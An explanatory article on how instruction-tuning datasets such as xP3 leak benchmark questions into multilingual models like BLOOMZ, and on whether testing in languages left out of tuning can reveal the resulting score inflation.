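# Test-set contamination in instruction-tuned language models and zero-shot evaluation in unseen languages

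## What instruction tuning, contamination and zero-shot testing mean

Test-set contamination is the presence, in a language model's training data, of questions from a test later used to score the model. A contaminated model can do well because it was trained on the answers, and readers cannot tell this from the score alone. The problem has grown with instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on large collections of solved tasks, many of them taken from the same public tests that researchers use for evaluation. Multilingual models are especially exposed because tests outside English are few and are often translations of one another. One proposed safeguard is to score a model in a language that its developers left out of training, in the hope that leaked answers will not help it there. Researchers who discuss this safeguard use "contamination", "zero-shot" and "unseen" in several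 senses, which explains some of their disagreements.

### From pretraining to instruction tuning

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text from the tokens before it. Nobody labels tasks or answers in this text. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, was pretrained on about 350 billion tokens in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question rather than an answer.

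Instruction tuning is further supervised training on tasks written as instructions, paired with their answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 existing research datasets and wrote ten templates for each. A template is text with blanks that a program fills in from the dataset. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, did the same across many languages, tuning BLOOM on a collection called xP3 and naming the result BLOOMZ.

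PAWS-X, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, gives a convenient item. One of its pairs sets "in order to defeat Slovak, Derek must become a vampire attacker" against "in order to become Slovak, Derek must defeat a vampire assassin", with the label "not a paraphrase". One of the templates that Sutawika and colleagues wrote for PAWS-X prints the two sentences, numbers them, and asks whether they "express the same meaning? Yes or No?" Put the Derek pair in the blanks and the database row has become an instruction whose correct response is "No". (The pair is only an illustration here; it need not be one that BLOOMZ trained on.)

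What the model learns from this depends on where the training penalty falls. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, give the standard formula. If a sample has tokens x₁ to xₙ and the response begins at position t, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed from j = t to j = n.

The tokens of the instruction come before t, so they add nothing to the sum. For the Derek item, training only raises the probability of "No" after this question. If the same item had appeared on a web page in pretraining, the loss would have covered every word of it, and the answer would have been a small part of it. Sutawika and colleagues also divide each token's loss by the length of its response, so that a one-word answer counts as much as a translated sentence.

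Some templates reverse the task. Wei and colleagues allowed up to three of these per dataset, such as one that asks for a film review with a given sentiment. For reading tests, Sutawika and colleagues include templates that supply the question and ask for the passage, which trains the model to write the test's own text.

### Benchmarks and what a score is worth

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, usually divided into three splits. Developers fit the model to the training split, use the validation (or development) split to choose between versions of the model, and keep the test split for the final score. In *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained on 49,401 English sentence pairs, picked the version with the best accuracy on the validation pairs, and reported results on the test pairs (about 2,000 of each per language).

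Those last 2,000 pairs serve only as a sample. Accuracy on them is a sound estimate of accuracy on all the pairs somebody might have written only if the model has had no prior exposure to the sampled ones. Suppose a model can answer a share *a* of new questions and has memorised the answers to a random share *c* of the test. Its score will be c + (1 − c)a, which is 76% when a = 70% and c = 20%. The extra six points are inflation, the part of a score that is due to contamination and would disappear on equivalent new questions. The same leak inflates a weaker model's score more, by ten points at a = 50%. Real models do not recall every leaked item perfectly, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than a prediction.

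Research on multilingual models relies on a few tests. Most are parallel benchmarks, whose items are the same in every language, usually because translators worked from one source. On multiple-choice benchmarks, researchers commonly compute the probability that the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its answer. Random guessing scores, on average, one divided by the number of options.

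- XNLI gives two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("You don't have to stay there" implies "You can leave"). Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, collected 7,500 new English items and had them translated, for 15 languages in all. Guessing scores 33%.
- XCOPA gives a situation and asks which of two sentences is its likelier cause or result. A girl finds a bug in her cereal: did she pour milk in the bowl, or lose her appetite? Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020), in *XCOPA*, made 100 validation and 500 test items in each of 11 languages. Guessing scores 50%.
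- XStoryCloze asks for the right ending to a four-sentence story. There are two endings to choose from, and the items exist in English and ten other languages, which *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) lists. Guessing scores 50%.
- XWinograd asks what a pronoun refers to, such as the trophy or the suitcase that it will not fit into. Guessing scores 50%. It covers six languages but is not parallel: Sutawika and colleagues point out that its language subsets are not translations of each other.
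- PAWS-X, in English and six other languages, asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. A coin toss scores 50%. Only 45.4% of the test pairs are paraphrases, though, so always answering "no" scores about 54.6%.
- XQuAD gives a passage and a question, and the model must find the answer in the passage. With no options to pick from, guessing scores close to zero.
- TyDiQA is also a question-answering test, but its questions were composed separately in each language, so it is not parallel.
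- FLORES-200 is a set of sentences for testing translation, with human versions in some 200 languages. Researchers often score translations with BLEU, which measures how many of the short word sequences in a machine's output also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for output that is too short.

Sutawika and colleagues print an XQuAD item that illustrates what "parallel" means. The question is how many sacks the American football player Jared Allen made in his career. The Vietnamese and Chinese versions have the same identification number and the same answer, 136.

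On XCOPA's 500 test items, a pure guesser's score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so 53% does not show that a model is doing better than guessing. On XNLI, a model could score well above the 33% expected from guessing with very little ability in the language. Conneau and colleagues found that in every language a word for "no", "not" or "never" was among the two strongest cues to a contradiction, and they cite an accuracy of 53% for an English system that was given only one sentence of each pair.

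### Degrees of contamination

Everyone agrees that training on the test file, answers included, is contamination, but definitions differ for less direct cases. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines training data as contaminated if it carries a signal for the correct label of at least one test item.

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of all or part of the test, either in one block or scattered among other documents. The taxonomy sorts altered copies by what has changed. Masking removes something, such as the wrong options of a multiple-choice question. Augmenting adds something, such as extra context. Noising changes the wording, as a paraphrase does, or substitutes another correct answer. Translation fits best under noising, because the words change but the question and its answer stay the same. This matters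 for parallel benchmarks such as XNLI and PAWS-X, which reuse the English labels in every other language. If the English answers leak and the model can use them across languages, the test is compromised in all of its languages.

Palavalli and colleagues do not count training on the test questions without the answers as contamination, though they expect it to raise scores somewhat. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) call it "raw text" contamination in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*. Their example is a test of recognising names in Wikipedia sentences. If a model was trained on Wikipedia with its link markup, that markup hints at where the names begin and end.

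The broadest case is task contamination, in which a model trains on the same task with different items. Palavalli and colleagues regard this as ordinary learning. Sainz and colleagues focus on which conclusions remain valid. They consider an experiment worthless if the test split leaked. If only the training or validation split leaked, the model can still be compared with others that used those splits, but nobody can claim that it did the task without training on it. OpenAI included part of the training split of GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training data, so Sainz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's GSM-8K results are not zero-shot.

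Palavalli and colleagues tested how much of a contaminated model's gain comes from seeing the test items themselves and how much from practice on similar items. They continued GPT-2 Large's pretraining on test items in one condition and on an equal number of fresh items from the same dataset in another, then fine-tuned both versions on the ordinary training split. On summarisation the two versions mostly scored about the same, so the gain from contamination was largely a gain from practice. Fine-tuning directly on the test split beat every other condition. GPT-2 Large is a small model from 2019, and the sizes of these effects may not carry over to modern models. But instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, which is a reason to worry more about test items that enter at that stage than about those in the pretraining text.

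Researchers also disagree about what contamination looks like inside the model. One view equates it with memorised text. Sainz and colleagues propose measuring the share of a test's examples that a model can reproduce when prompted with the examples just before them. A model that can recite the test has certainly seen it, but they admit that a model that cannot may also have trained on it. The other view equates contamination with knowledge that fails to generalise. Seeing a leaked question helps the model answer that question but not new ones of the same kind, whether or not it can quote any of them. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) moves towards this view by judging text-matching methods on whether the items they flag raise scores. Across 13 benchmarks and seven models, it found that contamination may affect scores much more than developers had reported in recent releases.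 The second view suits multilingual testing better, since a model that learned an answer in English may have no text to recite in Swahili.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Zero-shot most commonly means that the prompt contains no solved examples. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) uses the word this way when it compares a model's XNLI accuracy with no examples in the prompt to its accuracy with four. In this sense, the term doesn't describe what the model was trained on, so even a model that has memorised the whole test can be tested zero-shot.

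The second sense concerns the task, which the developers must have kept out of instruction tuning. Some earlier work excluded only the dataset being tested. Wei and colleagues excluded its whole family, so a model they tested on inference had seen no inference datasets. They also excluded paraphrase datasets from that model's training because the two tasks are so similar. Sutawika and colleagues treated inference, including XNLI, as a held-out task for BLOOMZ, but it would not qualify under this stricter rule because BLOOMZ was trained on PAWS-X, a paraphrase test.

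In the third sense, zero-shot means that the model has had no training examples for the task in the test language. Yang and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on nearly 50,000 English pairs and tested it directly in the other six languages, where it averaged 78.6% accuracy, against 87.2% when they added machine-translated training data in all of them. They call the first result zero-shot, although the model had been trained on the task in English. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) uses the term in the same way with XNLI.

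| Test | No examples in the prompt? | Task absent from tuning? | Language absent from tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ on a new Spanish paraphrase pair, with a bare instruction | Yes | No | No |
| The model of Wei and colleagues on English inference, with solved examples in the prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Multilingual BERT, trained on English pairs, on Korean PAWS-X | Yes | No | Yes |
| BLOOMZ on French XNLI, with a bare instruction | Yes | By the looser rule | No |
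| BLOOMZ on Thai XNLI, with a bare instruction | Yes | By the looser rule | Yes |

Even the last row does not rule out contamination, because the second and third senses concern tuning, and a test can also leak into pretraining. Held-out languages therefore need to be distinguished from unseen ones. Developers exclude a held-out language from instruction tuning, though it may appear in pretraining. If they tune BLOOM on English tasks alone, French is held out, but the model was still pretrained on a great deal of French. An unseen language is one that they did not deliberately include at either stage. The word "deliberately" is needed because web text always includes some text in unintended languages, and Sutawika and colleagues accordingly write of languages "never intentionally seen".

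Both terms describe a language in relation to a particular model. Haitian Creole and Quechua were missing from the pretraining data of the main models that Ponti and colleagues tested, which covered about 100 languages each, but another developer may well have included them. A language can also fit neither term. Twi, a West African language, is neither held out nor unseen for mT5, a second model that Sutawika and colleagues tuned on xP3. Twi is in xP3 but not in mT5's pretraining data, and all the Twi that the tuned model's developers deliberately gave it came as translation exercises from FLORES-200.

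## How public instruction datasets bring test questions into training

Instruction tuning needs tasks with known answers, and in many languages most of the tasks researchers have labeled are benchmarks. This is why all of xP3's Twi data comes from a translation test. People agree that tuning collections and tests draw on the same pool of labeled tasks, but they disagree about how much contamination inflates scores and whether testing in unseen languages can reveal it.

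### From a benchmark to a tuning collection

xP3 extends an English collection called P3, and BigScience's *P3 Prompting dataset* describes P3's templates as functions that turn a row of a dataset into an input and a target. (BigScience was the open research project, with hundreds of participants, that produced BLOOM.) The functions work on any row with the right fields, whether it comes from the training split or the test split, so everything depends on which splits the developers feed in.

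A script hosted on Hugging Face builds an extended version of xP3. Its writers list some splits to skip, most of them test splits, and explain in a comment that these test splits have hidden labels, which would come out as noise. They would only need this list if the script otherwise converted test splits along with the rest. That doesn't prove that BLOOMZ trained on any of them, because its developers may have set the converted test files aside. But in the comment, the script's writers give useless labels as their reason for skipping test splits and don't mention contamination.

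A validation split can also serve as the test set. XQuAD and TyDiQA have no public test split, so evaluators use the validation questions. Tuning on validation data is a minor problem when a separate test set exists, but here it means training on the questions used for scoring. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of language models on 16 datasets and 70 languages, scored BLOOMZ on these questions and warned that the model's tuning data probably included them.

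Test questions can also enter training data through translation or reuse in another benchmark. Indic-XNLI is a translation of XNLI into 11 Indian languages, so a model trained on XNLI has already been trained on the same questions in another language. XWinograd had only 16 Chinese items until Muennighoff, Sutawika and colleagues, who made xP3 and BLOOMZ, raised the number to 504 with items from CLUE, a collection of Chinese tests. Any tuning set that included those CLUE items would contain about 97% of Chinese XWinograd, and comparing dataset names alone would not reveal the overlap. The xP3 script on Hugging Face has a note about the duplication, and its main training list includes five other CLUE datasets but omits the one that supplied the XWinograd items.

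Instruction data written by a model can also contain test material, since that model may have learned from the same benchmarks. Alpaca and Vicuna are two instruction-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca's tuning data came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Vicuna's from ChatGPT. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, searched both sets for wording typical of particular tests and read the matches. Vicuna's data had 33 matches for RTE and 33 for WNLI (both are English inference tests, so these may well be the same 33), 28 for QNLI and one for FOMC, a test on financial text. Alpaca's had eight for SST-2, a sentiment test, and four for NewsMet, a test on metaphors. These matches are examples of the tasks and need not be copies of test questions.

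On the tests with more than one match, accuracy was 7 to 15 points higher than plain LLaMA's. But accuracy also changed a lot on tests where the search found no matches. Alpaca gained 24 points on CREPE and Vicuna lost 23 on CB. Since changes this large occurred without any matches, the gains can't be attributed to a few dozen matching examples.

Researchers may even leak a test by running it on a company's model. Li and Flanigan noticed that later GPT-3 models did notably well on FOMC, although its creators published it after the models' training data ended. The creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have trained on the data the creators sent, though outsiders cannot check this.

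### Why tuning teaches answers more directly than web text

Because the loss in tuning covers only the answer, the answer makes up a much larger share of the loss in a tuning set than on a web page. Suppose a reading item has a passage of 150 tokens, a question of 12 and an answer of three. On a web page, the answer supplies three of the item's 165 loss terms, or under 2%, while in a tuning set those three are the only terms.

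Tuning sets are also small. BLOOM was pretrained on about 350 billion tokens, and its largest version trained on only about 2.1 billion more to become BLOOMZ. A leaked item is therefore a far larger share of the tuning text than it would be of the pretraining text. It may also appear several times. The script for the extended xP3 allows up to 100,000 examples for each pairing of a dataset with a prompt. The English training pairs of PAWS-X all fit within that limit, so each pair could appear once under every prompt, in slightly different wording each time. Wei and colleagues instead took at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset and picked a template at random for each example.

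Web text that happens to contain a test question often lacks the answer. The best evidence is Wei and colleagues' contamination analysis of FLAN, their instruction-tuned model with 137 billion parameters. FLAN's pretraining text had more than two trillion tokens, so it was likely to include some test examples. As OpenAI had done for GPT-3, they marked a test example as dirty if any run of roughly 13 words in it also occurred in the pretraining text. They then compared FLAN's score on the clean examples with its score on the whole test. A lower score on the clean examples would suggest that contamination had inflated the overall score.

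The FLAN paper found a lot of overlap between test and training data but very little inflation of scores. Only 0.6% of examples in DROP and 0.9% in SQuADv2, two reading tests, had no overlap. But the shared text was almost always in the passage alone (99.6% for DROP and 97.2% for SQuADv2). The question and answer both overlapped in just five of SQuADv2's 11,153 examples, and in none of DROP's. FLAN had trained on the passages, which the tests give to the model anyway.

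Wei and colleagues flagged PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and ReCoRD as exceptions. Both ask for the best continuation of a text, so one complete sentence on a web page can contain both the question and the answer. In PIQA, both parts overlapped with the pretraining data in 93 of 1,838 examples. Even so, the clean scores on these two tests were less than half a point below the overall scores. XCOPA and XStoryCloze have a similar form, so pretraining is a more plausible source of leaked answers for them than for XQuAD.

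The analysis has obvious weaknesses. Datasets that are almost entirely dirty leave few clean examples to score. DROP had only 61, so the gap between FLAN's 33.0 on those and its 22.4 overall is surely noise. A search for shared runs of words also misses paraphrases and translations. The analysis covered only the pretraining data, and for the tuning data Wei and colleagues relied on leaving out every dataset of the type being tested.

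### What xP3 contains

xP3 is P3 plus 30 multilingual datasets. It covers 46 natural languages and programming code, to match ROOTS, the collection of text on which BigScience pretrained BLOOM. English makes up 39% of xP3, against 30% of ROOTS, and African languages such as Twi and Bambara form the tail. The new datasets include kinds of task that P3 lacked, such as translation, text simplification and writing programs.

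Muennighoff and colleagues divided the material by task, keeping inference, sentence completion and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) out of tuning so that these could serve as tests. The two lists in the Hugging Face script show this division, though they belong to an extended version of xP3 and may differ from the original in places.

- The main training list has PAWS-X in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. It has XQuAD in English, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese, Vietnamese and Hindi, and TyDiQA in six languages. It also has MLQA, another multilingual reading test, including versions that mix two languages in one item.
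- The evaluation lists have XNLI, XCOPA, XStoryCloze and XWinograd. They also have COPA and Story Cloze, the English originals of two of these, which keeps the originals from leaking the answers to their translations.

A test that one model's developers held out can easily end up in another model's training data. Muennighoff and colleagues released xP3all, which is xP3 with held-out evaluation sets added. In the script, the additions include XCOPA, XStoryCloze and XWinograd, but not XNLI. BLOOMZ was not trained on xP3all, but a developer who tunes a new model on it and then evaluates that model on BLOOMZ's held-out tests will be testing it on some of its training data.

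The makers of xP3 disclosed that it includes FLORES-200, so later researchers knew not to test BLOOMZ on that benchmark. *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) leaves BLOOMZ out of its FLORES-200 results for this reason. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* that the precaution was justified. They report implausibly high scores of 40 to 90 BLEU for a smaller BLOOMZ translating FLORES sentences into many languages. The precaution only works when developers list the datasets they tuned on and evaluators read the list.

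### BLOOMZ and GPT-4 on the same tests

Ahuja and colleagues scored BLOOMZ and GPT-4 on six of the multilingual tests, three of which were in BLOOMZ's tuning data. GPT-4 had eight solved examples in its prompt, or four on the reading tests. The scores below are averages over each test's languages. XQuAD and TyDiQA use F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with the reference answer, and the others use accuracy. The last column gives scores for multilingual BERT, a much smaller and older model, after training on each task in English.

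| Test | In BLOOMZ's tuning data? | BLOOMZ | GPT-4 | Difference | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | Yes | 82.2 | 73.0 | +9.2 | 81.9 |
| XQuAD | Yes | 70.7 | 68.3 | +2.4 | 64.5 |
| TyDiQA | Yes | 75.2 | 71.5 | +3.7 | 59.7 |
| XNLI | No | 54.2 | 75.4 | −21.2 | 65.4 |
| XCOPA | No | 60.4 | 89.7 | −29.3 | 56.1 |
| XStoryCloze | No | 76.2 | 96.5 | −20.3 | not tested |

BLOOMZ is ahead by about five points on average where it trained on the test's dataset, and behind by almost 24 where it didn't. Contamination may not explain the whole reversal, because a model tuned on a benchmark can gain by learning leaked items, by practising the task, or by picking up the expected form of an answer. Only learning leaked items inflates the score, since the other two would still help on equivalent new questions.

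Training on the task is enough to explain BLOOMZ's PAWS-X score, even without leaked test pairs. Multilingual BERT gets 81.9% after training on English pairs alone, practically the same as BLOOMZ. On XNLI, where BERT was trained on the task and BLOOMZ was not, BERT scores 11 points higher. Wei and colleagues report a similar pattern on PAWS, the English test behind PAWS-X. FLAN, tuned with all paraphrase data held out, averaged 61.5%, while a version of Google's T5 model trained on the task reached 91.9%. The 30-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of training because the models differ, but it is much larger than BLOOMZ's nine-point lead over GPT-4. PAWS-X test pairs may still have leaked, given how the build script treats test splits.

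The results on XQuAD and TyDiQA are more suspicious, because the scoring questions themselves were probably in the tuning data. BLOOMZ beats multilingual BERT by six points on XQuAD and by more than 15 on TyDiQA. Some of that lead must come from practice in more languages, since BLOOMZ trained on these tasks in six languages each and BERT only in English. BLOOMZ's XQuAD score of 70.7 is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the average includes languages missing from the main training list, such as Russian and Thai, and poor results in those could mask near-perfect recall in the six tuned languages. To settle whether BLOOMZ memorised the answers, someone would have to write new questions in the tuned languages and see whether its score fell.

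Answer format also accounts for part of the lead. Under exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference, BLOOMZ's advantage over GPT-4 grows to 12 points on both reading tests. The reference answer to the XQuAD question about Jared Allen's sacks is "136". A model that replies "136 sacks" is right, but it scores 67% on F1 and zero on exact match. BLOOMZ had thousands of chances to learn that XQuAD's reference answers are bare phrases from the passage, while GPT-4 had four examples in its prompt.

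BLOOMZ's heavy losses on the other three tests also have more than one cause. Six of XNLI's 15 languages and six of XCOPA's 11 were not intentionally included in its training data. Its XCOPA average was about 73% in the languages it trained on and 54% in the rest. But three of PAWS-X's seven languages were not intentionally included either, so unfamiliar languages can't explain the whole reversal. GPT-4 is also a stronger model.

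GPT-4 may itself be contaminated. Ahuja and colleagues asked it to fill in a form describing each dataset, with details such as its languages and structure. GPT-4 did this correctly for XNLI, PAWS-X, XQuAD and TyDiQA, and partly for XCOPA and XStoryCloze. They also considered when each dataset was released and whether its test data could be read online, and concluded that most of the 16 datasets were very likely in GPT-4's training data. Being able to describe a dataset is weak evidence that GPT-4 memorised its answers, because papers and web pages describe these datasets at length. GPT-4's two best scores in the table are also on XCOPA and XStoryCloze, which it could describe only partly. Still, GPT-4 has no published list of tuning data, unlike the model it is compared with, so its scores can't be assumed to be a clean baseline.

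### Why zero-shot prompting gives no protection

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, but the model's training data still can. Evaluators can discount a zero-shot score like BLOOMZ's on PAWS-X if they know what data the model was tuned on, but for most models they don't.

Li and Flanigan tried to find out how much this matters by running 12 models on 16 classification datasets and comparing results on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was older, so the model could have trained on it. In the other 56, it was newer. Models were significantly more likely to beat the majority baseline (the score for always giving the most common label) on the older datasets, with or without solved examples in the prompt.

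They then narrowed the newer group to the 51 pairs for which they also couldn't get the model to produce training examples of the task. Only one of the 51 beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin. If that result held generally, most of what people called zero-shot ability would have come from training on the task.

The finding probably doesn't hold generally. Li and Flanigan checked whether newer datasets were harder, and a fine-tuned baseline did no worse on them. The bigger problem is that at least 28 of the 51 pairs involve just four models whose training data ended in 2020 or earlier, and three of those models had no instruction tuning. Models without instruction tuning often do badly when given only an instruction, whatever they were trained on. They also can't follow a request to write out training examples, so they automatically pass the check that relies on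 it. The finding is good evidence about GPT-J and the original GPT-3, but weak evidence about what later models can do on a new task.

A comparison within the GPT-3 series avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-001 on datasets from before 2021 and significantly worse on datasets from 2021 onwards. If the update had only made the model better at following instructions, scores should have risen on both groups. Li and Flanigan conclude that the tuning favoured particular older datasets, and this seems the strongest part of their case.

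Li and Flanigan's other tests are harder to interpret. Later GPT-3 models could write examples of most of the tasks on request, but the examples did not have to match real ones, and a capable model can invent a sentiment question without having trained on any. Another test used Spider, in which models turn English questions into database queries. Li and Flanigan counted how often a model's output exactly matched the reference query even though the prompt didn't show the names of the tables and fields. Across models, these matches correlated with accuracy at 0.88. An exact match is good evidence of a leak if it includes a name the model couldn't have guessed. But better models will also guess more of the obvious names and write more correct queries, which would produce a correlation even without a leak. Li and Flanigan say that they cannot determine how much of the improvement came from contamination.

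### Newer models and reinforcement learning

All the models in these comparisons were released by early 2023, and the effects may differ in size for current models. Tan and colleagues (2026) complain that details about training data are often too vague to be useful, for open models as well as closed ones. When they needed a model with documented contamination, they used BLOOMZ, which dates from 2022.

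Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs, can also bring test questions into training. If the training problems include a test problem and a program rewards the correct result, the model can learn that result without being given the answer as text to imitate. Li and Flanigan warned against using closed models as zero-shot baselines, especially those tuned on instructions or with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they could not say how contaminated such models were.

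## The case for testing in languages left out of tuning

A developer who keeps a model's tuning data private may still say which languages it covers, which lets others test the model in a language that was left out. BLOOMZ's tuning data included PAWS-X in Spanish but not in German. The model may have memorised answers to the Spanish questions, but it can't have memorised German sentences it never read, so its German score should be a better guide to how well it recognises paraphrases. Nobody has to write new questions, because the German version of the test already exists with the same items and labels.

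The usual alternative is to search the training data for test questions, as Wei and colleagues did for FLAN. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar search for T0, an English model tuned on P3. But an outsider testing GPT-4 can't search its training data, and finding a match doesn't show that it raised the score. A comparison between languages uses the scores themselves, so in principle it can detect a leak by any route, including paraphrases, data written by another model, and reinforcement learning.

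### The formula and its three conditions

A model's score on a test in any language L has two parts:

score(L) = ability(L) + inflation(L)

Ability is what the model would score on equivalent new questions in that language, and inflation is whatever contamination adds. For a tuned language t and an unseen language u, subtracting one score from the other gives

score(t) − score(u) = [ability(t) − ability(u)] + [inflation(t) − inflation(u)].

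Suppose a model scores 84% on a test in Spanish and 60% in German. The 24-point gap measures the inflation in the Spanish score only if three conditions hold.

1. The language is really unseen. If German test items got into the tuning data or the pretraining text, the German score is inflated too.
2. Leaked answers don't carry over. A model that learned the answers in Spanish must be unable to use them on the German versions of the same questions.
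3. The difference in ability is known. BLOOM read a great deal of Spanish in pretraining and hardly any German, so BLOOMZ would do better in Spanish without any leak.

If German is unseen and no contamination carries over from other languages, the 60% German score is not inflated. Evaluators can then rank several models by their German scores, as long as both conditions hold for every model. They need to know the difference in ability between the two languages only to work out how inflated the Spanish score is. If the model is 20 points better at the task in Spanish, the inflation is 24 − 20 = 4 points.

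Breaking these conditions leads to errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model can answer 80% of new questions in Spanish and 60% in German, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. Its Spanish score is 20% + 0.8 × 80%, or 84%. If the memorised answers are useless in German, it scores 60% there, and the calculation above correctly attributes 4 points of the 24-point gap to the leak. Ignoring the difference in ability would attribute all 24 points to the leak, which is six times too much. If the memorised answers carry over completely, the model scores 68% in German. The gap is then 16 points, less than the 20-point difference in ability, and the calculation estimates Spanish inflation at minus 4 points. A leak that reaches both languages therefore makes a model look more evenly multilingual than it is.

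Nobody can observe ability directly, so evaluators have to estimate the difference indirectly. One option is to run a model that never trained on the test and measure its gap. Tan and colleagues used Llama 3.1, whose developers had not reported any training on FLORES, as this kind of control for BLOOMZ. Evaluators can also give the suspect model a second test that didn't leak, or compare two versions of one model, only one of which trained on the language in question.

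The wording of the instructions has to stay the same as well, because it can change a score by more than most leaks would. With English instructions, BLOOMZ averages 53% on XNLI. When Sutawika and colleagues had volunteers translate the instructions into each test language, the same model's average on the same questions fell to about 40%. An evaluator who wrote Spanish instructions for the Spanish test and German ones for the German test could create a gap between the two scores that had little to do with leaks or with how well the model understood the questions.

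### What BLOOMZ and mT0 held out

In 2022, Sutawika and colleagues held out both tasks and languages when they made BLOOMZ and mT0 by tuning BLOOM and Google's mT5 on xP3. The held-out tasks were inference, sentence completion and coreference. xP3 covered only BLOOM's 46 languages, while mT5 had been pretrained on 101, so dozens of languages that mT5 had seen in pretraining, such as Russian, were left out of mT0's tuning. Russian was not among BLOOM's pretraining languages either, so it was unseen for BLOOMZ. They also tuned versions of both models on P3's English tasks alone.

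For each test, Sutawika and colleagues drew five prompts at random, used the same five in every language, and reported the median result. Some earlier researchers had instead picked the prompts that worked best on validation questions, which makes the later score look better than what a new user would get.

Untuned BLOOM performed close to chance on all three kinds of task. Tuning it on English alone raised its average on multilingual sentence completion by over 50%, and tuning it on xP3 raised it further. The tuned models also improved on held-out tasks in languages that their developers had never intentionally included. On XNLI, accuracy rose in every such language, even Thai, which appeared only in traces in BLOOM's pretraining data. Sutawika and colleagues conjecture that the models were learning skills that depend on neither the task nor the language.

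Muennighoff et al. expected mT0 to do better if they tuned it on all 101 of its languages, but they used only BLOOM's languages "in order to study language generalization". For the unseen languages, what they call a contamination analysis measured how much text in each language was in the pretraining data, and did not search for test questions.

The experiment couldn't have detected inflation from tuning, because it tested unseen languages only on tasks absent from tuning in every language. If XNLI was missing from xP3, tuning on xP3 gave the model no XNLI answers to recall in Spanish, so such recall couldn't explain the gap between Spanish and German. Besides a language left out of tuning, a contamination check needs a benchmark that the tuning data included in some languages.

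| | Language in BLOOMZ's tuning data | Language left out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark in the tuning data | PAWS-X in Spanish | PAWS-X in German |
| Benchmark held out | XNLI in Spanish | XNLI in German |

The gap in the top row includes the difference in ability plus any inflation, while the gap in the bottom row should include only a difference in ability. Anyone who can run the model can estimate the inflation by subtracting the bottom gap from the top one.

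It would be a rough estimate, because the two tests differ in difficulty and in the score a model would get by guessing. A model that is ten points worse at inference in German might be five or fifteen points worse at spotting paraphrases. BLOOMZ was also tuned on paraphrase questions in Spanish but not in German, which could widen the gap in the top row without inflating the Spanish score.

For newer models, it is also hard to find a clean test for the bottom row. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects the results of earlier contamination studies on ten open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. It marks XNLI and XStoryCloze as contaminated in seven of the ten and XCOPA in nine. A benchmark's translations are usually published together, so a developer who collects one may well collect them all. Evaluators may therefore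 have to translate the test into a new language to get a version the model has not seen. That is still less work than writing a new test, since the questions and labels already exist.

### Later studies and their reasons

Researchers have continued to test models in languages left out of some stage of training, mostly to study transfer between languages. Their results are still useful here because they give some idea of how large the difference in ability is likely to be.

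The gap between scores in English and in an unseen language can be very large when the language was missing from pretraining. Dakle, Rallabandi and Raghavan (2022), in *Understanding BLOOM*, fine-tuned two small BLOOM models on English inference questions and tested them on XNLI in German. They chose German because BLOOM's pretraining data had none and because an earlier evaluation had skipped it. The models scored 37.8% and 34.7%, where guessing scores 33%. A GPT-2 model pretrained only on English did slightly better, at 40.6%, and models with German in their pretraining scored between 66% and 76%. The better of the two BLOOM models had reached 70% on a similar test in English. A gap of over 30 points can therefore appear without any training on the test questions, and it would hide a few points of inflation from contamination.

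The way models split up text may contribute to such gaps. *Bactrian-X* (Li, Koto and colleagues, 2023) found that BLOOM and LLaMA needed two to three times as many tokens in languages absent from their pretraining data as a model that covered all the languages did. The study also translated 67,000 instructions into 51 languages, had ChatGPT write the responses, and used them to tune BLOOM and LLaMA. It reported that the tuned models beat the original ones in "unseen" languages, which is easily misread as languages left out of tuning. The term referred to languages missing from the base model's pretraining, which for LLaMA included ten of XCOPA's 11. The comparison can't serve as a test in languages left out of tuning, because the tuning data covered 52 languages and an "unseen" language could still have tens of thousands of tuning examples.

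The difference in ability seems to be much smaller when a language is missing only from a model's tuning data and not from its pretraining data. Han, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, tuned mT5 on either P3 or KORANI, their collection of 51 Korean datasets, and tested each version on held-out tasks in the other language. Tuning in the other language still beat the baseline, by 20.7% in English and 13.6% in Korean. On several tasks, such as summarisation, it worked about as well as tuning in the test language.

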